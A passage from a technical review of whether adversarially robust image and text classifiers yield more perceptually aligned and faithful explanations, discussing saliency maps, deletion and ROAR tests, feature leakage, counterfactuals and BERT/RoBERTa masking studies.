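The link was much weaker for individual images. Within a single MNIST network, images farther from the boundary also had better-aligned maps, but none of the ImageNet networks showed a visible correlation. On ImageNet, the gradient also pointed slightly away from the image about as often as towards it. Because the measure takes the absolute value, a wider spread in both directions raises the median by itself. The ImageNet result therefore supports the link for networks on average, but a good-looking map doesn't show that the network is robust on that particular image.

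A high alignment score is also not quite what a person would want from an explanation, because a map that reproduced the whole photograph, including the river, would get the highest possible score. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. They note that the black areas in an image of a digit add nothing to the numerator of the score, even when the absence of ink there matters.

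### The same effect without adversarial training

Etmann and colleagues used gradient regularisation, so the resemblance does not seem to require adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it with randomised smoothing. They trained a network on ImageNet photographs with added random noise and then smoothed it. Starting from a photograph, they followed the gradient step by step to raise the score of another class, with a total ℓ2 change of up to 40, which is large enough to see easily.

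With an ordinary network, this only made the photograph grainy, but with the smoothed network, recognisable features of the target class appeared, as they did with an adversarially trained network. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, whereas at 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Images that Kaur and colleagues generated from random starting points often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes.

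This experiment doesn't test saliency maps directly, because a saliency map shows one gradient at one real image, whereas Kaur and colleagues followed a long series of gradients away from the original. They also judged the results by eye. But their main network was trained with random noise rather than attacks, so the resemblance is unlikely to be peculiar to adversarial training.

### Robustness off the data manifold

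In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation that covers all of these defences. They assume that real images occupy a thin, curved surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Moving along this surface turns one realistic image into another, for instance by tilting a bird's head, while moving off it adds something closer to static.

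Their argument starts with a theorem about any differentiable network. Let g be the gradient of one of its outputs, and g_off the part of g at right angles to the surface. Very small Gaussian noise u changes the output by about g·u. Averaging the squared changes gives

E[(change from the off-manifold part of u)²] / E[(change from all of u)²] = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The left side is the network's sensitivity to static relative to its sensitivity to noise in general. The right side is the share of the squared gradient that lies off the surface. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 1 perpendicular to it, both sides are 0.1. A network that is largely insensitive to static therefore has a gradient that looks like a realistic change to the image, and vice versa.

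Another theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which uses the true probability of every image under every class. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a distractor, which carries no information about the class, and a signal, which is the smallest set of pixels that remains. They prove that this classifier's gradient is confined to the signal, because changing the distractor would not change the prediction.

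Two hypotheses connect these theorems to saliency maps. Srinivas and colleagues suppose that a gradient matches human perception if and only if it lies on the signal manifold, the surface formed by the signal parts of images. They also suppose that robust training makes real networks robust to changes off that manifold. The second hypothesis is surprising because gradient regularisation and adversarial training treat all directions alike. They argue that only the on-manifold part of the gradient helps accuracy. A network has to respond to some realistic changes to tell the classes apart, but no data lie off the manifold, so training can shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient with almost no loss of accuracy. They concede that this argument applies to the data manifold and may not hold exactly for the signal manifold.

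Srinivas and colleagues tested gradient regularisation, randomised smoothing and adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds. They estimated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As they strengthened each defence, the networks became steadily less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while their sensitivity to on-manifold noise barely changed. Beyond some strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

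To measure perceptual alignment, Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to compute the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. They compared this direction with each network's gradient, treating both as pictures, using LPIPS, a standard measure of visual similarity. For all three defences, the similarity rose with robustness up to a moderate level, then declined. Networks for small ImageNet images showed the same pattern. The researchers call the stage of decline excessive robustness, and conclude that a defence should not make a network more robust than the best possible classifier.

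That decline fits the toy problem with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. Every feature there carries information about the label, so the best possible classifier uses all of them. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features and reduces its accuracy from 99.2% to 95%, which would count as excessive robustness. The maps of Gong and colleagues kept getting sparser up to their largest budget, so sparsity may continue to increase with the budget even as perceptual alignment declines.

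The tests support the account only indirectly, because the generator's gradient describes the whole image, including any background. A resemblance to it therefore does not show that a network ignores distractors. Srinivas and colleagues tested this in a further experiment by adding the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor, then putting noise on either the digit or the letter. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network.

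The definition of a signal also causes problems in natural photographs. If kingfishers usually appear near water, the water carries information about the class and belongs to the signal. The best possible classifier would then highlight the water, and a birdwatcher would not say the map matches the bird. Srinivas and colleagues accept that with many varied classes there may be no distractor, so even an ideal gradient may highlight everything.

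### A map that looks right but does not explain the decision

Even a gradient that outlines the object perfectly can misrepresent the decision. Suppose a network distinguishes kingfishers from sparrows using two numbers, the brightness b of the bird and the brightness w of the water. Its logits are

z_kingfisher = 2w and z_sparrow = 0

When w is 0.8, the probability of "kingfisher" is 0.832, whatever the value of b. The gradient of the kingfisher logit is 0 for the bird and 2 for the water, and correctly shows that the network uses only the water. Now add 5b to both logits:

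z_kingfisher = 2w + 5b and z_sparrow = 5b

The softmax cancels the added term, so the probability is still 0.832 and does not depend on b. But the gradient of the kingfisher logit is now 5 for the bird and 2 for the water. The birdwatcher would prefer this map to the old one, although painting over the bird would not change the prediction.

The gradient of the difference between the two logits still marks only the water. The map for the sparrow logit now highlights the bird as strongly as the kingfisher map does. A pattern that appears in the maps for every class probably has little to do with choosing between the classes.

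Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why the logits of real networks might contain such a picture. If we read a logit as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of the class, its gradient points towards more typical images. The gradient will look like the object if this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images, but a network can classify accurately without that resemblance.

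Srinivas and Fleuret trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, one to bring its implicit density closer to the data and the other to push it further away. The second network had the noisiest gradients, yet it classified 74.87% of the test images correctly, compared with 72.20% for the first, whose gradients looked much more like the objects. They also generated images by following each network's gradients and ran them through a separate classifier, which recognised 72.75% of the images from the first network and 16.40% of those from the second. It recognised 59.47% of the images from an ordinary network and 80.07% of those from one trained with gradient regularisation, although that training is not designed to model the data.

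A gradient can therefore look good because of what the network has learned about images in general, even if that has little to do with how it chooses between classes. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture, but do not prove, that adversarial training has a similar effect to training the implicit density. They advise against using logit gradients to explain predictions.

This objection does not undermine all of the earlier evidence. Tsipras and colleagues showed gradients of the loss, in which a shift common to all the logits cancels out. Etmann and colleagues used the logit of the predicted class, but reported that their observations also held for the difference between the top two logits. The objection applies more strongly to the evidence from Kaur and colleagues. They raised the average logit of the target class because this gave more convincing pictures than the cross-entropy did, and part of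 what makes those pictures convincing may play no role in the network's decisions.

When a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so random differences from training can easily dominate a map of the loss gradient.

### Comparison with surgeons' annotations

A more demanding test is whether a map marks the evidence an expert would use. Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) ran this test on bone fractures in *Secure Diagnostics*. They took five robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, and one ordinary network. They replaced the last layer of each network and trained only the new layer, on 9,246 X-rays labelled as fractured or healthy. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

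Orthopaedic surgeons marked the points they considered critical for the diagnosis on 69 X-rays of fractures. Najafi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of these points that fall within the highest-ranked pixels of an explanation map. The top 5% of pixels in a random map would cover about 5% of the points, and the top 15% would cover about 15%.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Vanilla gradient, top 5% | Vanilla gradient, top 15% | Integrated gradients, top 5% |
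|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 86.96% | 31.65% | 62.72% | 29.11% |
| Swin | 82.21% | 26.02% | 59.08% | 23.15% |
| NIG | 79.45% | 20.85% | 47.99% | 20.57% |
| Revisiting | 78.85% | 33.28% | 60.88% | 26.30% |
| Light | 69.37% | 17.47% | 40.47% | 9.80% |
| Standard | 0% | 10.39% | 25.84% | 3.64% |

All five robust networks had better coverage than the ordinary one. With integrated gradients, the ordinary network's maps did slightly worse than a random map. The surgeons also looked at maps for ten of the images and agreed that the more robust networks focused more on the relevant features.

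Among the robust networks, coverage does not follow robustness closely. The fourth most robust network has the highest vanilla-gradient coverage at the strictest threshold, and the third most robust has one of the lowest. The networks also differ in architecture, and the ordinary one is less accurate on unaltered X-rays, at 93.48% compared with 97.63% to 99.21% for the others. Either difference could explain part of the gap in coverage.

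Najafi and colleagues froze all layers but the last, so the networks learned their features from everyday photographs, not from fractures. The robust networks may just respond more to edges, and a fracture is an edge on or near the contour of a bone. The surgeons noticed that the gradient maps often highlighted where bone contours meet fracture lines. Scoring a plain edge detector on the same X-rays would show how much of the coverage is due to edges.

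The vanilla gradients are also gradients of a logit, so a shift common to both logits could have influenced them. With only two classes, the paper could easily have used the difference between the logits instead. It also describes its experts inconsistently, mentioning an orthopaedic surgeon in one place, a radiologist in another and two surgeons in a third. The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that robustness itself moved the maps onto the fractures.

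### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead cut an image into patches and compute attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. Two networks in the fracture study, Swin and Light, appear to be transformers. At the strictest threshold, their vanilla-gradient coverage was 26.02% and 17.47%, higher than the ordinary network's but lower than that of the two best networks. Swin did poorly with another explainer, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity to its activity on a reference image. Swin's top 5% of pixels covered only 12.24% of the marked points, compared with over 31% for the two best networks.

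Results on attention are less favourable to perceptual alignment. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after adversarial fine-tuning. In the first layer, the fine-tuned models attended to bright spots or blank areas of the background instead of the meaningful content. Their attention maps were also nearly identical across images, with similarities of 0.98 and 0.985 for two fine-tuning methods. These maps would therefore be worse explanations after the defence than before.

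*PatchGuard* (2025), which trained transformers to find anomalies in images, reports that patches in the last layer attended to more of the other patches in the adversarially trained model than in the ordinary one. Attacks did less damage on images where attention was more widely spread. This wider attention contrasts with the sparser gradient maps of robust convolutional networks.

These two results make it unsafe to assume that a defence which improves gradient maps will also improve attention maps. They don't contradict the findings on gradients, because attention in one layer shows where that layer gathers information, and later layers can discard or recombine that information. The input gradient of the same model might therefore still highlight the object.

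### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. For a rejected loan application, it might be the same application with less debt. Like an evasion attack, the usual method follows gradients to lower the loss for the target class, and it penalises distance from the original input. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real members of the target class. For images, plausibility is close to perceptual alignment, because an implausible counterfactual looks like the original with added noise.

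*Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, measured how adversarial training affects the plausibility of counterfactuals. It compared small networks trained on MNIST digits and on tabular data about California house prices, either normally or against PGD attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. For each network, Senthilkumar generated counterfactuals for five sets of 100 inputs and computed their average distance from the nearest real examples of the target class. One search method stopped as soon as the network predicted the target class, while another continued well past the decision boundary, until the network's gradient for that class almost vanished. In the table below, lower numbers mean more plausible counterfactuals.

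| Training | Digits, at the boundary | Digits, beyond it | Housing, at the boundary | Housing, beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.437 | 0.390 | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Weak attack | 0.416 | 0.262 | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Medium attack | 0.411 | 0.236 | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| Strong attack | 0.412 | 0.221 | 1.196 | 2.762 |

For digits, adversarial training made the counterfactuals more plausible in both searches, especially beyond the boundary, where training with stronger attacks gave more plausible results. For housing, it made them more plausible at the boundary but less plausible beyond it. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the region the network rates as most typical of a class away from the real data. Training with the strongest attack also reduced accuracy on unaltered data, from 85.7% to 77.1% for housing and from 98.1% to 96.9% for digits. A change that leaves a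 digit readable can make a house's data describe a quite different house, so the premise that people ignore such changes fails for tabular data.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on tabular data. Its method uses counterfactuals in two ways during training. It treats unfinished counterfactuals, in which every feature has changed only slightly, as adversarial examples, and it penalises finished ones that differ from real data. The adversarial part alone had mixed but mostly positive effects on plausibility across nine datasets, and it clearly helped on real tabular data. Altmeyer supervised the earlier thesis, but the two studies used different attacks and distance measures, which may explain why their results disagree. The full method made counterfactuals 15.6% more plausible on average by the main measure, although two datasets showed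 no significant change.

The objection about logits also applies to both studies. The search rewards a high logit for the target class as well as a high probability, to keep counterfactuals faithful to what the network has learned. Adding the same function to every logit would therefore change the counterfactuals without changing any prediction. Some of the gain in plausibility may come from the implicit density that Srinivas and Fleuret describe rather than from better reasons for the decision.

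More plausible counterfactuals can also be harder to find, which matters to people who want to act on them. Robust training stops small, unrealistic changes from flipping the prediction, so the search has to make larger changes and sometimes fails. On credit-card default data, every search reached the target class with the ordinary network, but only 72% did after counterfactual training.

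## Whether the highlighted features are the ones the model uses

A map that resembles the object may still highlight pixels the network ignores, so experimenters test faithfulness separately by altering the input and seeing how the output changes. But defended and undefended networks can respond very differently to the same alteration, so it is hard to tell whether a defence has improved the explanation or only changed how the network responds to the test.

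*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and the model's training must have included the kind of altered input used in the test. The most common tests do not account for the second condition.

### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, the experimenter ranks the pixels by attribution and replaces them with a neutral value such as grey, a few at a time from the highest-ranked down. After each step, the experimenter records the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average probability. If the attributions are faithful, the probability falls quickly, so a lower score is better. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores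 the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two similar measures that researchers use for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain.

Deletion scores are risky for comparing a standard network with a robust one. Suppose two networks distinguish kingfishers from sparrows. In the standard network, a bird's beak, wing and tail add 2, 1.5 and 0.5 to the kingfisher logit minus the sparrow logit. The robust network relies on the same parts in the same proportions but is less confident, so they add 1, 0.75 and 0.25. A blank image gives a difference of zero in both. For both networks, an explainer correctly ranks the beak first, the wing second and the tail third. The last column of the table shows a variant of the standard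 network in which each grey patch also lowers the difference by 1.

| Parts deleted | Standard | Robust | Standard, with a reaction to grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Beak | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Beak and wing | 0.622 | 0.562 | 0.182 |
| All three | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| Average | 0.746 | 0.669 | 0.486 |

Every map here is perfect, yet the robust network gets a better deletion score than the standard one because its probabilities start lower. The standard network does better on the insertion test, scoring 0.833 against 0.741. With its reaction to grey patches included, the standard network gets the best deletion score of all. Even if the experimenter deletes the parts in the worst possible order, it scores 0.613, which is better than the robust network's score with a perfect map.

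In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) found the same contradiction in real networks. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures for ImageNet. With every type of explainer they tried, the adversarially trained networks did better on deletion and the ordinary ones did better on insertion. One of the five architectures, ResNet-50, had an average confidence of 0.89 after ordinary training and 0.56 after adversarial training. Across the networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average deletion score. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence.

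*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of explainers also depended heavily on the neutral value used to replace deleted pixels. It applied more than 15 explainers to a single ResNet-50 and filled the deleted pixels with noise, a constant, local averages or a partly preserved spectrum. Vision transformers showed the same instability.

A test in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) avoids most of these problems. The test blanks one patch of the image at a time, records how far the logit falls, and computes the rank correlation between these falls and the attribution in each patch. In the kingfisher example, the falls are (2, 1.5, 0.5), (1, 0.75, 0.25) and (3, 2.5, 1.5). The order is the same each time, so all three maps correctly get a perfect score.

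Hesse and colleagues also fine-tune the network on images, half of which have one random patch blanked, so that its training includes blanks. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.94% to 53.97% on images with the most damaging patch blanked, and barely changed its accuracy on intact images. Part of the original loss of accuracy therefore came from blanks being absent from its training, not from missing evidence. The test would suit comparing standard and robust networks, but fine-tuning a robust network would have to include attacks, or it might undo some of the defence.

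Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image instead of blanking out parts of it, and count a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of a more faithful map. They concluded that robust networks' maps look more plausible but are not generally more faithful. Their robust networks were a Bayesian network and a ResNet-18 trained with random noise, so the result does not directly concern adversarial training. The test is also biased against robust networks. It resembles an evasion attack, and a network that resists small changes will lose less accuracy however good its map is.

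### Removing pixels and retraining

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deals with unfamiliar blanks by training a new network. The experimenter computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels (say the top 40%) with a constant, and trains the new network on the altered training images. If the maps marked informative pixels, the new network's accuracy on the altered test images will be low. The blanks are not unfamiliar to this network, because its training images contained them, and the original network's confidence doesn't affect the score.

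But ROAR measures whether the marked pixels carry information about the label, not whether the original network used them. If the original network relies on the river, a map that marks only the bird is unfaithful but would still score well, because removing the bird removes evidence the new network could have used. Redundant data cause the opposite error. If every pixel carries the same information, removing some of them changes nothing, so even a faithful map scores badly. Hesse and colleagues add that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class, as when the blanks form a grey silhouette of the object. Given these problems, it is not surprising that ROAR, deletion and insertion rank explainers differently, as the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports.

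Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR so that it compares both ends of a ranking. They keep only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, set the others to zero, and train a new network. They then do the same with the k% of pixels that have the smallest gradients. The score is

DiffROAR(k) = test accuracy with the top k% − test accuracy with the bottom k%

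A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means pixels with small gradients are more informative than those with large ones.

Shah and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They averaged each score over five runs. After ordinary training, the gradients ranked SVHN pixels better than chance, but at most values of k they ranked Fashion-MNIST pixels no better than chance. Both ResNets had negative scores whenever k was below about 40%. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets. With k at 20%, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255.

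Shah and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the gradient of the loss. A shift common to all logits cancels in that gradient, so such shifts cannot be the whole explanation. Ranking pixels by absolute value partly explains why ordinary networks did poorly. When Shah and colleagues took the signs of the gradient and the pixel into account, an ordinary ResNet-18 did better, though still worse than the robust ones. The results also depended on retraining, since without it small fully connected networks passed the test whether or not their training included attacks.

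Larger attack budgets raised the scores on all four datasets. But Gong and colleagues found that DiffROAR rose with a small budget and fell back with their largest, 0.10 (about 25/255), so the two results may come from different parts of the same curve.

### Data whose informative region is known

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR depends on the assumption that retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image consists of two stacked blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

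Both ordinary and robust networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Their predictions almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blacked out the square pattern, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the square pattern, while those of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks highlighted only the digit. This is stronger evidence than ROAR provides, because the blackout shows what the networks themselves depend on.

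Shah and colleagues call the error "feature leakage", meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, they put the digit at the top of every image. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

A smaller problem shows how leakage arises and why adversarial training can prevent it. An input has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are 0. A classifier that predicts the sign of the sum of the first five features is always right. The gradient of that sum is 1 for each of the five, although only one of them decided the prediction. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same fault when it separates the classes by the largest possible margin, even though it could represent a function with a better gradient.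 In their experiment, an ordinarily trained network spread its gradient equally over the five features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 can shift the sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which is enough to flip its sign. A classifier can resist this by ignoring any feature between −0.35 and 0.35 and counting only the excess beyond that range. The informative feature falls from 1 to 0.65 at worst, so it still counts, and the attacker cannot push the other four outside that range. On the original input, this classifier's gradient is 1 at the informative feature and 0 everywhere else. A network that Shah and colleagues trained against this attack also highlighted only the informative feature.

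The ordinary classifier's gradient correctly shows that a signal in any of the five positions would change the score. It misleads only a reader who wants to know what produced this particular prediction. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would avoid this error in the ten-feature problem, because they multiply by the feature's value, which is zero in the empty positions. But the square pattern in BlockMNIST is not empty, and integrated gradients marked it too. So did three other gradient-based or backpropagation-based methods and occlusion, which covers one region at a time and measures the change in the output. None of these methods showed leakage in the robust networks.

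### Three defences compared

Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021) used ROAR to compare maps from ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*. They trained the robust network against 20-step PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They produced its maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, so the fair comparison is with SmoothGrad on the ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on CIFAR-10. Lower accuracy means that the map highlighted more informative pixels.

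| Map | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.00% | 89.27% | 87.68% | 82.17% |
| Gradient, ordinary network | 91.08% | 88.86% | 86.34% | 80.04% |
| SmoothGrad, ordinary network | 90.20% | 86.37% | 80.18% | 69.91% |
| SmoothGrad, robust network | 88.40% | 81.45% | 74.50% | 63.74% |
| Occlusion, ordinary network | 85.96% | 79.31% | 71.04% | 57.71% |

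The plain gradient of the ordinary network is hardly better than a random map. SmoothGrad improves on it, and adversarial training improves on SmoothGrad by 2 to 6 points. The gap was similar on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy with 80% of the pixels removed was 32.65% for the ordinary network and 26.51% for the robust one. The robust network's maps tend to follow outlines, and greying out those pixels may leave the outline visible. That would raise the retrained network's accuracy and make the robust maps look worse, so this effect is unlikely to explain their advantage.

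Occlusion on the ordinary network did even better on CIFAR-10. Much of the apparent unfaithfulness of ordinary networks' explanations may therefore come from using gradients to produce them, and a slower method can find informative pixels without any defence. Zeng and colleagues measured about 1.9 seconds per explanation for occlusion and 0.02 seconds for a plain gradient.

Zeng and colleagues also conclude that a robust network's map can explain the ordinary network more faithfully than the ordinary network's own map, but their test, ROAR, cannot support this. ROAR uses neither original network once the maps exist, so a map gets the same score whichever network it is supposed to explain.

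In their supplementary material, Zeng and colleagues (2021) add two defences to the comparison, again using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but with plain gradient maps. One is Jacobian regularisation, their name for gradient regularisation, with a penalty weight of 0.5. The other is defensive distillation, with the first network's logits divided by a temperature of 100 to soften its probabilities. Their graph shows that adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the retrained networks most and Jacobian regularisation slightly less, while defensive distillation stayed close to ordinary training. Consistent with these scores, the maps from adversarial training and Jacobian regularisation resembled the object, while those from the distilled network did not.

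Zeng and colleagues infer that only maps people can understand are faithful, but their own test of attack budgets complicates this. As the budget grew, the maps looked more like the image and scored higher on the alignment measure of Etmann and colleagues, but their ROAR results did not steadily improve. Across ℓ2 budgets from 1 to 2.5, accuracy with 80% of the pixels removed stayed between 63.7% and 66.4% with no clear trend. For 20-step ℓ∞ training it was 67.5% at a budget of 4/255, 66.3% at 8/255 and 71.7% at 16/255, so the strongest defence gave the least informative map. Beyond a moderate budget, maps that look more like the image do not seem to be more informative.

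### Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP

Most of this evidence concerns gradients, but Nourelahi and colleagues tested a wider range of nine explainers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both the ordinary and the robust version of an architecture classified correctly. Besides deletion and insertion, they used two localisation tests. The pointing game checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. For the stricter test, they drew a box around the highlighted area and checked whether its overlap with the human-drawn box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. Neither test depends on the network's confidence, but both rely on the assumption that the network uses the object and not the background.

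The robust networks did significantly better on localisation only with the gradient-based explainers, which were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP. Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference with Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, and the heatmaps from the two kinds of network looked alike on most images. They also found no significant difference with the perturbation-based explainers, which included LIME and RISE, a method that averages many random masks weighted by the network's score. The defence may still affect these explainers, but any effect on localisation is probably small.

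SHAP's improvement may not carry over to Kernel SHAP, which estimates the attributions from the model's outputs alone. The version that Nourelahi and colleagues used computes gradients for each of its 200 samples, so it is a gradient method in practice. On deletion, all of the explainers, including Grad-CAM and LIME, seemed to improve with robustness, but the difference in confidence makes those scores unusable as evidence.

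An ordinary network with a good explainer can also locate objects better than a robust network with a poor one. Averaged over ten ordinary and robust networks, Grad-CAM passed the stricter localisation test on 62% of images, compared with 47% for the plain gradient, 45% for LIME and 43% for SHAP. Someone who only wants a map that finds the object may therefore gain more from changing the explainer than from adversarial training, which reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.15% to 56.25%. Two further ResNet-50 networks, trained on both unaltered and attacked images with a method called AdvProp, had localisation scores between those of the ordinary and robust networks and accuracy of about 77%, slightly above the ordinary network's.

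### Gradients and the decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, give a geometric reason why gradient methods benefit. "Normal" in the title refers to the vector at right angles to the decision boundary. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is this vector. It gives the direction that changes the decision fastest, so Wang and colleagues regard it as the only faithful explanation.

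A typical image network is piecewise linear. Its hidden units are mostly ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function, so the input space divides into many small regions, each with a different gradient. The nearest decision boundary may lie several regions away from the image. The gradient at the image is then perpendicular to the boundary that its own region's linear function would produce if extended, and may not be perpendicular to any real boundary.

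Smoothness limits the error. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary, and suppose that between x and x′ the gradient g changes by at most λ per unit of distance. Then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

where n is the normal vector at x′. If λ is 0.1 and the boundary is 2 away, the gradient differs from the normal by at most 0.2. Adversarial training tends to make the gradient change more slowly, which lowers λ, but it also moves the boundary away from the image. The bound therefore becomes tighter only if λ falls faster than the distance grows.

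To test this, Wang and colleagues used several attacks to find a nearby point on the decision boundary for each of 1,500 ImageNet photographs, then measured the ℓ2 distance between the gradient there and the gradient at the original image. The average distance was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50. It fell to 0.41 after training against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3, and to 2.25 and 1.61 after training against ℓ∞ attacks with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. This agrees with the theory, although the ℓ2 distance also shrinks when both gradients get shorter. Comparing the angles between the gradients would show how much of the fall is due to better alignment.

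The experiment also differs from the theory in which gradient it uses. With more than two classes, the boundary between two of them is where their logits are equal, so its normal is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Wang and colleagues define their boundary map by the gradient of a single logit. Adding the same input-dependent term to every logit would therefore change the map without moving any boundary.

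Their account also suggests a way to improve explanations without a defence. Boundary-based integrated gradients use the nearest adversarial example as the baseline instead of a black image. On one localisation measure, the share of attribution that falls inside the human-drawn box, the ordinary network scored 0.50 with standard integrated gradients and 0.54 with the boundary-based version. The network trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 0.65 and 0.74. The boundary-based version thus recovers some of the benefit of robustness, but the robust network scored higher even with the standard method. The robust network may also rely on different features, which changing the baseline cannot reproduce.

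Wang and colleagues point out that the analysis does not cover Grad-CAM or perturbation methods. LIME and occlusion already measure the output over a wider neighbourhood, so they depend less on the slope at a single point. This may be why adversarial training improved the perturbation methods so little in the localisation tests.

### Text classifiers and recent tests

Attacks on text usually replace words with synonyms or misspell them, because no change to a word is imperceptible. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on such attacks and explained their predictions with LIME. They removed up to ten of the words that LIME ranked highest and measured the average fall in the model's confidence. An explanation counts as more faithful if the fall is larger.

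| Training | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (MR) | Business reviews (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, synonym attack | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, attack with words from a language model | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, synonym attack | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

The synonym attack raised every score, though mostly by small amounts. The other attack lowered two of BERT's three scores. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa's near-zero scores may mean it is less interpretable.

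Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, dispute that inference. They argue that masking tests measure how a model reacts to damaged text. In one example, a model rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with a probability of 99.1%. They replaced words with a marker for unknown words, starting with those the explainer ranked most important. After they replaced "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the probability was 71.7%. Two more replacements left only "words", and the probability rose to 94.8%. The explainer had picked sensible words, but the text got the worst possible score because the prediction stayed positive throughout.

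Crothers and colleagues trained 32 models on attacked text, one for each combination of four datasets, four attacks and two architectures (BERT and RoBERTa). They explained the predictions with integrated gradients and masked the top-ranked words until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of words they had to mask. They found no consistent effect of adversarial training across the datasets. On unattacked film reviews and tweets about climate change, every score stayed within 4 points of the original model's. On two datasets of online comments, labelled as toxic or not, all 16 scores rose, in one case from 5.0 to 86.9.

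Those large rises do not necessarily mean better explanations. Over 90% of the comments in one of the two datasets are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment should rarely make it toxic. The original RoBERTa model kept its prediction throughout the masking for 86% of the comments in that dataset, which was arguably correct but lowered its fidelity score. A model that wrongly classified masked inoffensive comments as toxic would score higher.

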